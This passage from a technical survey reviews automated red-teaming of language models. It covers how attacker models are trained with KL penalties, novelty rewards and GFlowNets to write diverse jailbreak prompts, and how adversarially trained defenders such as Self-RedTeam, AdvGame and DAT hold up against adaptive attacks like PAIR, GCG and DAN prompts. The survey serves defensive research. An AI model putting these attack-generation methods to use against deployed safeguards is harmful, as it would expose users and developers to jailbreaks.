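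A larger β gives more variety but also more harmless prompts. Suppose the reference model writes each of the three exploits once in a million prompts, and all its other prompts have a reward of zero. At β = 0.05, the optimal attacker almost always writes an exploit, and the three appear about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. At β = 0.1, the split is more even, but 96% of the attacker's prompts are harmless. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) found the same trade-off in practice, with a stronger penalty making the prompts more varied but much less effective.

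GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards to cancel the reference model's influence. Every output above a quality threshold gets the reward of a common good output, plus β times the log of how many times rarer it is under the reference model. In the last row of the table, exploit 3's reward would rise from 0.9 to 1.92, and the optimal attacker would write all three exploits equally often. But training can only raise the reward of a prompt the attacker has already written, so this doesn't help with exploits it never samples.

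### The smoothed worst-case loss

If the reward is the defender's loss, the optimal attacker's value becomes a function of θ:

$$\widetilde{W}_\beta(\theta) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(L(\theta, x')/\beta)\big]$$

This is a smoothed version of the worst-case loss. For three equally likely prompts with losses of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9, the smoothed loss is 0.951 at β = 1, close to the average of 0.95. It rises to 0.958 at β = 0.1 and 0.989 at β = 0.01, approaching the maximum of 1.0. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) derives the same formula for adversarial training and shows that it approaches the ordinary worst-case loss as the penalty goes to zero. In a one-dimensional example in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024), a strong penalty spreads the attack almost evenly over the allowed range, and a weak one concentrates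 it around the worst input.

Differentiating the formula gives

$$\nabla \widetilde{W}_\beta(\theta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(L/\beta)\,\nabla_\theta L\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(L/\beta)\big]} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p^*}\big[\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x')\big]$$

So the defender's average gradient over the optimal attacker's samples equals the gradient of the smoothed loss. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the equivalent result for groups of training problems from Danskin's theorem. The theorem gives a gradient here because the penalized problem has a unique maximizer, $p^*$, even when several prompts have the same loss. A small enough step against a non-zero average gradient therefore lowers $\widetilde{W}_\beta$.

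A step against the optimal attacker's average gradient may still raise the ordinary worst-case loss. In the earlier example of two tied inputs with conflicting gradients, suppose the reference model generates input 1 nine times as often as input 2. The optimal attacker does the same, and the step lowers the smoothed loss at a rate of 0.73 but raises the loss on input 2.

With an optimal attacker, this rise corrects itself. As the loss on input 2 grows, the attacker samples input 2 more often. It samples the two inputs equally often once the loss on input 2 exceeds the loss on input 1 by β log 9, which is 0.22 at β = 0.1. The rarer an exploit is under the reference model, the further its loss can rise before the attacker generates it often.

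This gives a general bound. Let $F$ be a family of prompts, such as all phrasings of one jailbreak, with total reference probability $\pi_F$ and a loss of at least ℓ on each. Leaving every other prompt out of the average can only lower it, so

$$\ell - \beta \log\frac{1}{\pi_F} \;\le\; \widetilde{W}_\beta(\theta) \;\le\; W(\theta)$$

The smoothed loss can therefore understate the loss on a family by up to β times the negative log of the family's probability under the reference model. At β = 0.1, this gap is at most 0.46 for a family that makes up 1% of the reference model's output, and 1.4 for one that makes up a millionth. If training brings the smoothed loss down to 1.0, the loss on the rarer family could still be 2.4. For a single 30-token suffix with a perplexity of 12, the gap could be as large as 7.5, which is too large for the bound to be useful. The bound is informative only for exploits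 that can be phrased in many ways or that the reference model already writes fairly often.

### How training narrows the attacker further

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing a bad target distribution and failing to reach a good one. An attacker whose target is 51% exploit 1, 31% exploit 2 and 19% exploit 3 may still end up writing only exploit 1, which is a failure to reach the target. But the objective penalizes this failure only slightly. Its optimal value in that example is 0.958, and always writing exploit 1 gives 0.890. Dropping only exploit 3 lowers the value by just 0.02, a difference that noise in training could easily hide.

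The penalty for missing exploits is small because the objective measures the shortfall as $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, an average over prompts that the attacker writes. The opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$, averages over the target and becomes infinite if the attacker gives any part of the target zero probability. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) fits a generative adversary in this second direction, partly because the gradients are less noisy. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the textbook description of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$ as mode-seeking applies to models too simple to match their target. A flexible model would reach $p^*$ by minimizing either divergence if training found the global optimum.

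Reinforcement learning may narrow the attacker long before that. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026), the analysis treats each exploit as a single choice with its own adjustable score and follows exact gradient ascent on expected reward. If $a_i$ is the amount by which the reward of exploit $i$ exceeds the current average, then

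$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Training scales each exploit's update by its current probability, so common exploits gain faster than rare ones that are just as good. Suppose an attacker starts by writing exploit A 2% of the time, exploit B 1% of the time and harmless prompts otherwise, and both exploits earn a reward of 1. Solving the equations shows that when harmless prompts have fallen to 2.6% of its output, A makes up 94.3% and B 3.0%. A is then 31 times as likely as B, up from twice as likely. The optimal attacker under a KL penalty toward the starting model would keep the ratio at two to one, so the rest of the imbalance comes from training.

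KL regularization can prevent this collapse, although Sinha and colleagues say that it happens regardless. The penalized objective has a single optimum, in which both exploits keep some probability, but a weak penalty may correct the imbalance very slowly. In a real language model, exploits also share parameters, so making one more likely can make another more or less likely.

The proposed remedy divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. The attacker then has a stable point where probabilities are proportional to rewards, which gives 35%, 33% and 32% for the three exploits. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good goals, GRPO concentrated on one goal, while the corrected version found all four and reduced the error in the distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. A developer applying this to an attacker would first have to decide which prompts count as the same exploit, since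 two samples rarely match word for word.

### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues instead pay the attacker for writing prompts unlike its earlier ones. In simplified notation, they maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x') + \lambda_1 N_{\text{words}}(x') + \lambda_2 N_{\text{meaning}}(x')\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda_E H(p_\phi)$$

$N_{\text{words}}$ is high when a prompt shares few short word sequences with the attacker's earlier prompts. $N_{\text{meaning}}$ is high when the prompt's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, is far from the embeddings of those earlier prompts. The entropy $H$ rewards randomness, which was not enough alone because an attacker can choose at random among a small set of dissimilar prompts and still miss most exploits.

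The attacker was a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters. In one task, it extended film reviews to make another GPT-2 model continue them with toxic text. The novelty rewards made its prompts more varied without making them less successful. Against instruction-following models, the rewards made its prompts both more varied and more successful.

Hong and colleagues evaluate every prompt the attacker writes during training, not only those from the finished attacker. This suits the method because a prompt becomes less novel as it is repeated, so the attacker keeps moving on to different prompts. A developer who trains a defender only on the final attacker's output would lose much of the variety.

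*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in the embedding reward, which compares each prompt with the average of all earlier ones. After writing 10,000 similar prompts, an attacker can repeat an unusual one 100 times and change the average by only about 1%, so the repeats still count as novel. DiveR-CT instead compares each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours, so a prompt has no novelty left after 16 repetitions.

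DiveR-CT also requires only a minimum level of harmfulness instead of maximizing it, which gives the attacker more room to vary its attacks. The table compares the methods at similar success rates against a small GPT-2 assistant. Higher diversity scores are better.

| Method | Attack success | Diversity of wording | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 |
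| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 |
| Curiosity-driven, less weight on harm | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 |
| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 |

Most of the improvement over plain reinforcement learning comes from adding novelty rewards, and DiveR-CT adds a smaller gain. DiveR-CT sets a minimum for the average harm score and raises or lowers a multiplier on that score until the average meets the minimum. At any moment, the attacker still gets a higher reward for a score of 0.96 than for 0.83, although Zhao and colleagues say that they treat all prompts above the minimum equally. The method works more like an automatic setting for the weight on harm.

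To test the prompts as training data, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-2 assistant on a mixture of ordinary instructions and successful attacks paired with refusals. On three public sets of attacks, the assistant tuned on DiveR-CT's prompts was the most robust, followed by the one tuned on curiosity-driven prompts. This is useful evidence because none of the test prompts came from the methods being compared, but the only defender tested was very small.

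When successful prompts are rare, novelty rewards can also lead the attacker to produce varied prompts that fail. Against chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, the curiosity-driven attacker's prompts remained varied but succeeded much less often. DiveR-CT, which adjusts its weight on harm automatically, produced prompts that were more varied and succeeded more often.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

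A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to a chosen positive score $R$. For an attacker, training minimizes

$$\big(\log Z_\eta + \log p_\phi(x') - \log R(x')\big)^2$$

where $Z_\eta$ is a learned estimate of the total score over all prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt exactly when $p_\phi = R/Z_\eta$. Unlike ordinary policy gradients, the method can learn from any prompt, including old ones in a replay buffer. If an exploit should make up 19% of the output but the attacker writes it once in 10,000 prompts, the loss on a stored copy is about 57, so neglecting it produces a strong correction.

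Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models*, applied this to attackers with the score

$$R(x') = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\log c(x', y)\big]\Big)\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x')^{1/\gamma}$$

where $c(x', y)$ is the probability that a classifier considers the defender's response $y$ toxic. With γ = 1, the target is the same as the KL-penalized optimum for a reward of average log-toxicity. A GFlowNet therefore addresses collapse during training but keeps the built-in preference for prompts that the reference model finds likely. Lee and colleagues give an example of two grammatical prompts that both draw out toxic responses. Their reference terms differ by 57 on a log scale, so the target makes one of them over 10^24 times as likely as the other.

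Their second stage reduces this preference. They collect all prompts from the first stage that pass thresholds for toxicity and fluency, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model to reproduce them. Each prompt gets equal weight, so one just above the thresholds counts as much as the best one. But an exploit with 900 collected phrasings still gets more total weight than one with ten.

The table shows attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model with safety training, and then tested on ten other models.

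| Training method | Success against Gemma-2b-it | Success against ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with a KL penalty | 98.5% | 90.8% on one, 0% on nine |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 4.5% to 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then supervised stage | 85.2% | 22.9% to 77.2% |

The policy-gradient attacker had the highest success rate, but its prompts were almost identical and useless against nearly every other model. The supervised stage made a large difference to the GFlowNet attacker. In a run against Llama-2-7b-chat, this stage took about two hours, after nearly 42 hours for the first stage. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach with newer models. Success rose from 8% after supervised fine-tuning alone to 79% with both later stages, and the average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to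 0.54.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate version of Gemma-2b-it for each attack method, training it to refuse 1,024 of that method's prompts. The version trained on their two-stage attacks resisted attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods, but none of the other versions resisted the two-stage attacks.

#### Removing exploits that the attacker has already found

GFlowNet attackers can still settle on the exploits that are easiest to find. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes one that mostly wrote variations of a single privacy violation. The GFlowNet prompts looked fairly diverse by the usual embedding distance, but they fell into only a few categories of harm.

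Yun and colleagues periodically fine-tune the defender to refuse the attacks found so far, then restart the attacker from its original parameters. The old exploits no longer earn a reward, so the new attacker has to find others. The variety of the collected prompts levelled off after about five rounds, and the extra fine-tuning added 6% to the training time.

They then tuned fresh defenders on each method's prompts and attacked them with prompts from all the methods. Averaged over four models, the defenders blocked 81.5% of attacks when tuned on plain policy-gradient prompts, 82.9% with novelty rewards, 91.0% with a GFlowNet and 99.7% with the full procedure. Attacks from the full procedure succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender tuned on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a defender tuned on the full procedure's prompts. The tuned model's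 scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but none of them tests whether it refuses harmless requests.

#### Stable-GFlowNet

The estimate $Z_\eta$ is hard to learn for a space as large as all possible prompts, and errors in it can make training unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, remove it by comparing pairs of prompts:

$$\left(\log\frac{p_\phi(x'_1)}{p_\phi(x'_2)} - \log\frac{R(x'_1)}{R(x'_2)}\right)^2$$

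The constant cancels, and the optimum is unchanged. They also ignore pairs whose scores differ too little to distinguish from the classifier's noise. Finally, they replace the reference probability in $R$ with a fluency filter, which gives a prompt a score of zero if its least likely tokens are too improbable. Prompts that pass the filter are scored only on toxicity.

Each attacker generated 1,024 prompts against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Kwon and colleagues grouped similar successful prompts and counted each group as one attack. They also tested the prompts on defenders tuned to refuse one method's attacks.

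| Attacker | Success, original model | Distinct attacks | Success, defender tuned on GFlowNet attacks | Success, defender tuned on Stable-GFlowNet attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 | 0.03% | 0% |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 36.8% | 4 | 0.10% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 4.69% | 0.03% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 22.53% | 0.75% |

PPO and Stable-GFlowNet have almost the same success rate, but PPO's roughly 939 successful prompts contain only three distinct attacks. A high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of coverage. The number of distinct attacks depends on how similar two prompts must be to count as the same attack, but the results against tuned defenders don't rely on that choice and support the same conclusion.

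The fluency filter contributed more than the pairwise loss. The pairwise loss raised the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 20 when the reference probability stayed in the score. Replacing the reference probability with the filter raised it from 14 to 67 under the old loss, and both changes together gave 108. The target itself therefore seems to have caused much of the lack of variety, as the formula for $p^*$ predicts. Some fluency constraint is still necessary. Without one, neither version found any successful attacks, because the classifier gives gibberish a toxicity of 0.2 to 0.3 and the attackers learned to write gibberish.

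### Whether one maximizer is enough

The worst-case loss depends only on the most damaging prompt for each example, so finding that prompt is largely enough for an attacker that runs an exact search from scratch after every defender update. Once the defender resists one exploit, the search returns another, so successive updates produce a variety of exploits. The remaining problem is that gradients conflict when exploits tie.

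A trained attacker can't switch so easily, because it has to write the next exploit before it can learn that it works. In the example with reference probabilities in the ratio 1 : 0.01 : 0.0001 and β = 0.1, suppose the defender has learned to resist exploits 1 and 2 completely. The optimal attacker would then write exploit 3 about 45% of the time. The existing attacker writes it about once in 27,000 prompts, and until it does, reinforcement learning has no successful attack to reinforce. Training may stop before then, leaving the attacker failing and exploit 3 still open.

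The objection also assumes one maximum per example. Paulus and colleagues' attacker receives a request, so even if it wrote only one suffix for each, the defender would see a different prompt for every request. The attackers of Lee, Yun, Kwon and their colleagues write the whole prompt without receiving a particular request. There is then only one maximization in total, and a collapsed attacker supplies one prompt for the entire training run. Their experiments may therefore exaggerate how much mode-seeking harms an attacker that receives requests, although such an attacker can still use the same trick on every request.

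Training on varied attacks doesn't guarantee a robust defender either. Kwon and colleagues also tested Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that succeeded only 7.4% of the time but whose successful prompts, 75 in total, were nearly all distinct. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 56% of the time against a defender tuned on Jailbreak-R1's prompts, but only 23% of the time against one tuned on the GFlowNet's 18 distinct attacks. The two GFlowNet attackers share a starting model and have similar objectives, which may explain part of the difference.

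## How defenders trained this way fare against fresh attacks

If a defender resists the attacker it trained against, training may only have moved its weaknesses to where that attacker can't find them. A better test is to freeze the trained defender and run a new search against it. Like the training attacker, the new search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but the defender wasn't trained to reduce this new bound. Suppose the training attacker reaches an average loss of 0.4 on the finished defender, and two new searches reach 1.1 and 1.9. The worst-case loss is then at least 1.9. If both searches had also stopped at 0.4, the defender might be robust, or all three methods might have missed the same exploit.

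Evaluations have to search for attacks against the defender itself. Many benchmarks instead replay fixed prompts that worked on other models, which takes little compute but underestimates what a determined attacker can do. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that an attacker who knows which defence is in use will probably optimize against it.

Defences can do much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 well-known defences of various kinds, most with success rates above 90%, where the original papers had reported rates near zero. In tests of prompt-injection defences on Qwen3-4B, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found an average success rate of 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive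 ones. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* found that adversarially trained models were much easier to break than earlier attacks had suggested. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents, although its adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one, mainly against weak defences. A careful test therefore counts a defender as broken if either kind of attack succeeds.

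### Self-RedTeam and its guarantee

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model as both attacker and defender. Their system, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in 2025. As attacker, the model is instructed to rewrite a request, disguising it if it is harmful or making it look suspicious if it is harmless. The same model, now instructed to act as defender, answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A classifier, WildGuard, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. The defender earns a reward for harmless responses and for refusing only harmful requests, and the attacker earns the negative of that reward. Every batch trains the model in both roles.

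Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem that, in an idealized version of this game, a defender at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to every possible prompt. At a Nash equilibrium, neither the defender nor the attacker can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. The defender maximizes the average reward $V$ and the attacker minimizes it. An unsafe response has a reward of −1, a plain refusal has a reward of 0, and no safe response scores below 0.

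The proof is by contradiction. Let $a^*$ and $d^*$ be the attacker and defender at equilibrium, and suppose the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt $x_0$. Let $a_0$ be an attacker that always writes $x_0$, and $d_0$ a defender that refuses everything. Then

$$V(a^*, d^*) \;\le\; V(a_0, d^*) = -1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad V(a^*, d^*) \;\ge\; V(a^*, d_0) \;\ge\; 0$$

The first statement holds because the attacker can't gain by switching to $a_0$, and the second because the defender can't gain by switching to $d_0$. The two statements can't both be true, so no such prompt exists.

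The weakest assumption in practice is that the attacker is a best response over all prompts. Suppose one prompt still breaks the defender, but the attacker practically never writes it. Neither role then receives a training signal to change, so training appears to have converged. It hasn't reached an equilibrium, because an attacker that always wrote that prompt would win every time, but the training results wouldn't show this.

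An approximate version of the theorem shows how much depends on this. If the attacker could gain at most $\varepsilon_A$ by changing its behaviour, and the defender at most $\varepsilon_D$, the same argument gives, for every prompt $x'$,

$$r(x', d^*(x')) \;\ge\; -(\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_D)$$

Here $\varepsilon_A$ is the attacker's shortfall from the worst case, which nobody can measure directly. If it is 1 or more, the bound is trivial, since no reward is below −1. The guarantee therefore assumes that the shortfall is small, which is in doubt. *MAGIC*'s theorem avoids this assumption, but it instead assumes that the defender already gives the best response to every prompt.

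The other premises are easier to satisfy or repair:

- The proof treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, but language models sample. Suppose the attacker's usual prompt allows a reward of at most 0. On another prompt, the defender gives an unsafe response 40% of the time and a safe response worth 1 otherwise. Its average reward there is 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to switch, and the unsafe responses can persist at equilibrium. The reward used in the experiments avoids this problem because the best response earns the same amount on every prompt.
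- In practice, the attacker also earns a reward for keeping the original request's intent. Liu and colleagues treat this and similar rewards as constraints on the two players, and argue that the proof then applies unchanged. But the constraints exclude both of the alternatives that the proof uses, since $a_0$ ignores the request and $d_0$ refuses harmless ones. Letting each player change its behaviour only on harmful requests repairs the argument, but the guarantee then covers only faithful rewrites of the training requests.
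- The definition of equilibrium lets one player change while the other stays fixed. Self-RedTeam's two roles share their weights, so an update to one can also change the other.
- "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, which can make mistakes.

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one, and their tests suggest that it didn't. During training, the share of harmless responses to the model's own attacks settled near 100%. The researchers then tested the trained defenders against three other attacks: AutoDAN; PAIR, which uses a language model to revise a prompt after each failed attempt; and X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation. The table gives each attack's success rate before and after training.

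| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Every rate fell, but all would be close to zero at the equilibrium the theorem describes. X-Teaming attacks through long conversations, which the training never covered because the attacker wrote only single prompts.

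Self-play still had advantages over training on fixed attacks. WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 51.4% of the time after training on fixed attacks and 27.2% after self-play. When Liu and colleagues added ordinary fine-tuning to preserve the model's conversational ability, the rates were 50.5% and 37.2%. With the added fine-tuning, self-play had no advantage on DAN, a collection of prompts that ask the model to play a character without restrictions (10.4% against 10.6%).

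The attacks also became more varied in self-play. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, rose from 1.9 to 4.6. The classification has 35 tactics, so even the self-play attacker concentrated on a small share of them.

### AdvGame

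In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train the attacker and defender as separate models. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks on instruction can't also be a safe defender. Their system, AdvGame, dates from December 2025 and has the same first author as AdvPrompter.

For each request, the attacker writes two versions, and the defender writes two responses to each version that keeps the request's original intent. A language model judge picks the defender's better response to each version, then compares the attacker's two versions using those responses. The attacker therefore trains against a defender slightly better than the current one. Both models learn from these comparisons by direct preference optimization.

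The attacker's reward isn't the negative of the defender's:

| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect | Make the defender comply |
| Harmless | Comply | Make the defender deflect |

Deflecting means offering safe, related information without answering the request. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. Swapping the goals instead means the attacker has to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless requests look harmful.

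Paulus and colleagues show that this game has a unique equilibrium if each player can set the probability of every text independently. This result is weaker than Liu and colleagues' theorem because the KL penalty keeps the probability of every response, including harmful ones, above zero. The equilibrium defender's response also depends on the original request, while the real defender sees only the attacker's version and has to guess the intent.

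AdvGame generates its training texts with averaged copies of the two models. After each update, the averaged weights $\bar\theta$ move towards the current weights θ:

$$\bar\theta \;\leftarrow\; (1-\gamma)\,\bar\theta + \gamma\,\theta$$

Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.95 and call it a decay rate. With this value, the formula would make the copy follow the current model closely, but a decay rate of 0.95 usually means the copy keeps 95% of its old weights. They report that the exact value made little difference. The averaged defender is also the one they test.

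#### Attacks on the finished defender

The table gives success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. AdvGame's attacker had ten tries per request.

| Defender | AdvGame's attacker | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 40.9% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame | 11.3% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

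PAIR and TAP did no better against the AdvGame defender than the attacker it had trained with. This is encouraging because both searches are independent of the training and, like AdvGame's attacker, write readable prompts.

GCG, which can write gibberish, succeeded more than twice as often as any other attack, and slightly more often than it did against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues aimed only at readable attacks, arguing that a filter can detect the rest. For a defender without such a filter, GCG's 25.3% success rate is the best estimate of vulnerability in this table.

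The GCG result also shows how misleading fixed prompts can be. HarmBench includes attacks prepared in advance on other models, some of them generated with GCG. These attacks succeeded against the AdvGame defender only 4.7% of the time.

The main limitation is that AdvGame's attacker comes from the same point in training as the defender. Paulus and colleagues don't report a refitting test like the one for AdvPrompter, so the 11.3% figure may underestimate how well a newly trained attacker could do with the same ten tries.

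Results were less consistent for Llama-3.1-8B. PAIR, TAP and AdvGame's attacker succeeded against the trained defender in 9.1% to 12.8% of attempts, but the DAN prompts succeeded in 42.0%, compared with 49.3% for the original model. Three other hardened models, built on the closely related Llama 3, complied with at most 1% of DAN prompts. Compliance with harmless requests that resemble attacks also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%, while for Qwen it fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this difference to the Llama attacker, which they think covers a narrower range of prompts.

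#### What the attacker's training added

Paulus and colleagues also trained Qwen defenders with one part of the method removed at a time. The table gives success rates for three fixed sets of attacks.

| Version | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
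| No averaged copies | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The fixed attacker learned to produce the required format but not to write better attacks. Training against it still achieved most of the improvement, reducing attack success on WildJailbreak by 53.0 points, compared with 61.1 for the trained attacker. On the HarmBench attacks, the two defenders performed almost equally. Paulus and colleagues conclude that training the attacker is important, but paired judgments and averaged copies mattered much more in this comparison.

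The comparison uses fixed prompts, so it may miss the main benefit of a trained attacker, which should appear when attacks are adapted to the defender. Running PAIR and TAP on the fixed-attacker version would be a better test. The result also differs from *MAGIC*'s, where training the attacker mainly reduced over-refusal. The two systems may have settled at different points on the same trade-off.

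Averaged copies don't always help. When Paulus and colleagues replaced preference optimization with GRPO, generating texts with averaged copies raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 22.3% to 55.6%. GRPO training was also unstable in their experiments, but *Learning to Attack and Defend* made it work against the same Qwen2.5-7B defender, with several separate reward scores and an attacker trained in advance.

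### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues blame the choice of training prompts for many of the remaining failures. They divide the defender's error into two parts. One comes from not finding the worst change to each training prompt. The other comes from training on a small set of prompts that doesn't represent the many ways people could ask for the same harmful thing. In their view, earlier methods work on the first part and neglect the second.

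Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), works backwards from a harmful answer. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text at any position, so it can write a prompt that would plausibly come before a given answer. For each harmful request, they generate 1,000 prompts this way, test them on the original model and keep the 16 most effective. They then train the defender with a continuous search that alters each prompt's embeddings. They don't train the diffusion model against the defender. The defender affects only which of the generated prompts they keep.

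They prove a bound on the error from using the diffusion model's prompts in place of real ones:

$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{diffusion}}| \;\le\; 2M\varepsilon$$

Each $R$ is the average worst-case loss over one source of prompts, and $M$ is the largest size the loss can have. ε is the total variation distance between the two sources, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. With $M$ = 3 and ε = 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 0.6. For two models of long texts, ε can easily be much larger, and at ε = 1 the bound is uninformative because it holds for any two distributions. Since $R_{\text{real}}$ is an average over prompts, an exploit that people rarely write has little effect on it even if the exploit always works.

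The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests from a different benchmark, against defenders based on Llama 3 8B. Best-of-N makes many random changes to the spelling and case of a prompt, and the diffusion attack generates prompts the same way DAT does for training.

| Defender | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion attack | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
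| Continuous search only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT (both) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The two middle rows show the separate effects of prompt coverage and the search around each prompt. The defender trained only with the continuous search resisted random misspellings but not new phrasings, while the defender trained only on the diffusion prompts had the opposite weakness. DAT resisted both fairly well. On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded against DAT on 18% of requests, compared with 75% to 93% for other adversarially trained models.

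However, these totals depend mostly on the diffusion attack, which is hardly new to a defender trained on the same kind of prompt. The published rates allow a rough estimate without it, because the share of requests broken by at least one of the other attacks, including repeated sampling on the plain request, must lie between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates. That gives 8% to 18% for DAT and 13% to 17% for the defender trained with the continuous search alone. A defender that Hu and colleagues call MixAT, trained on a mixture of token-based and continuous attacks, comes out at 4% to 10%. DAT therefore has no clear advantage on Llama 3 when the diffusion attack is excluded.

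Two further experiments support the coverage explanation. In the first, the diffusion attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22% as the number of diffusion prompts per request rose from 1 to 16. In the second, defenders trained on the 16 most effective prompts resisted 78% of diffusion attacks, while those trained on the 16 least effective resisted 39%, at similar levels of compliance.

DAT reduced helpfulness as much as the continuous search did. Models trained with either method complied with 46.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 66.0% for the original model.

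### Telling the explanations apart

A failure against a fresh attack can have several causes, and each suggests a different remedy. Different experiments on the same frozen defender would help to distinguish these causes:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect fitting or too few samples | Give the same attacker more training or more tries | Success rises |
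| Too small an attacker | Train a larger attacker in the same way | Success rises |
| Missing exploits | Train new attackers from other starting points, within the same limits | Success rises with new kinds of attack |
| Too narrow a set of allowed prompts | Run the same search with and without the limits | Success rises only without them |
| Judge error | Have people check the responses | Success falls |

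#### The amortization gap

AdvGame's results show little sign of a large amortization gap on readable prompts. Its attacker succeeded on 11.3% of requests against its own defender, and PAIR and TAP, two searches that start afresh for each request, did no better. This is only weak evidence, because both are limited searches that also rely on a language model to propose prompts.

AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 40.9% of requests against Self-RedTeam's defender, which almost always resisted its own attacker. Both attackers started from Qwen2.5-7B and wrote readable prompts in a single generation, so network size can't explain why Self-RedTeam's attacker failed to expose these weaknesses.

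The number of tries may explain part of the difference. A defender that resists about 95% of single attacks would still fail at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time, which is close to the measured rate. Giving Self-RedTeam's own attacker ten tries on the same requests would show how much of the difference remains.

#### Missing exploits

DAN prompts succeed 42.0% of the time against AdvGame's Llama defender, the clearest sign that AdvGame's attacker missed an exploit in training. These prompts are readable and written by people, and other defenders have learned to refuse them. Some may be longer than anything AdvGame's attacker could write, in which case the problem would be the set of attacks allowed in training. Testing only the short prompts would show whether length explains the result.

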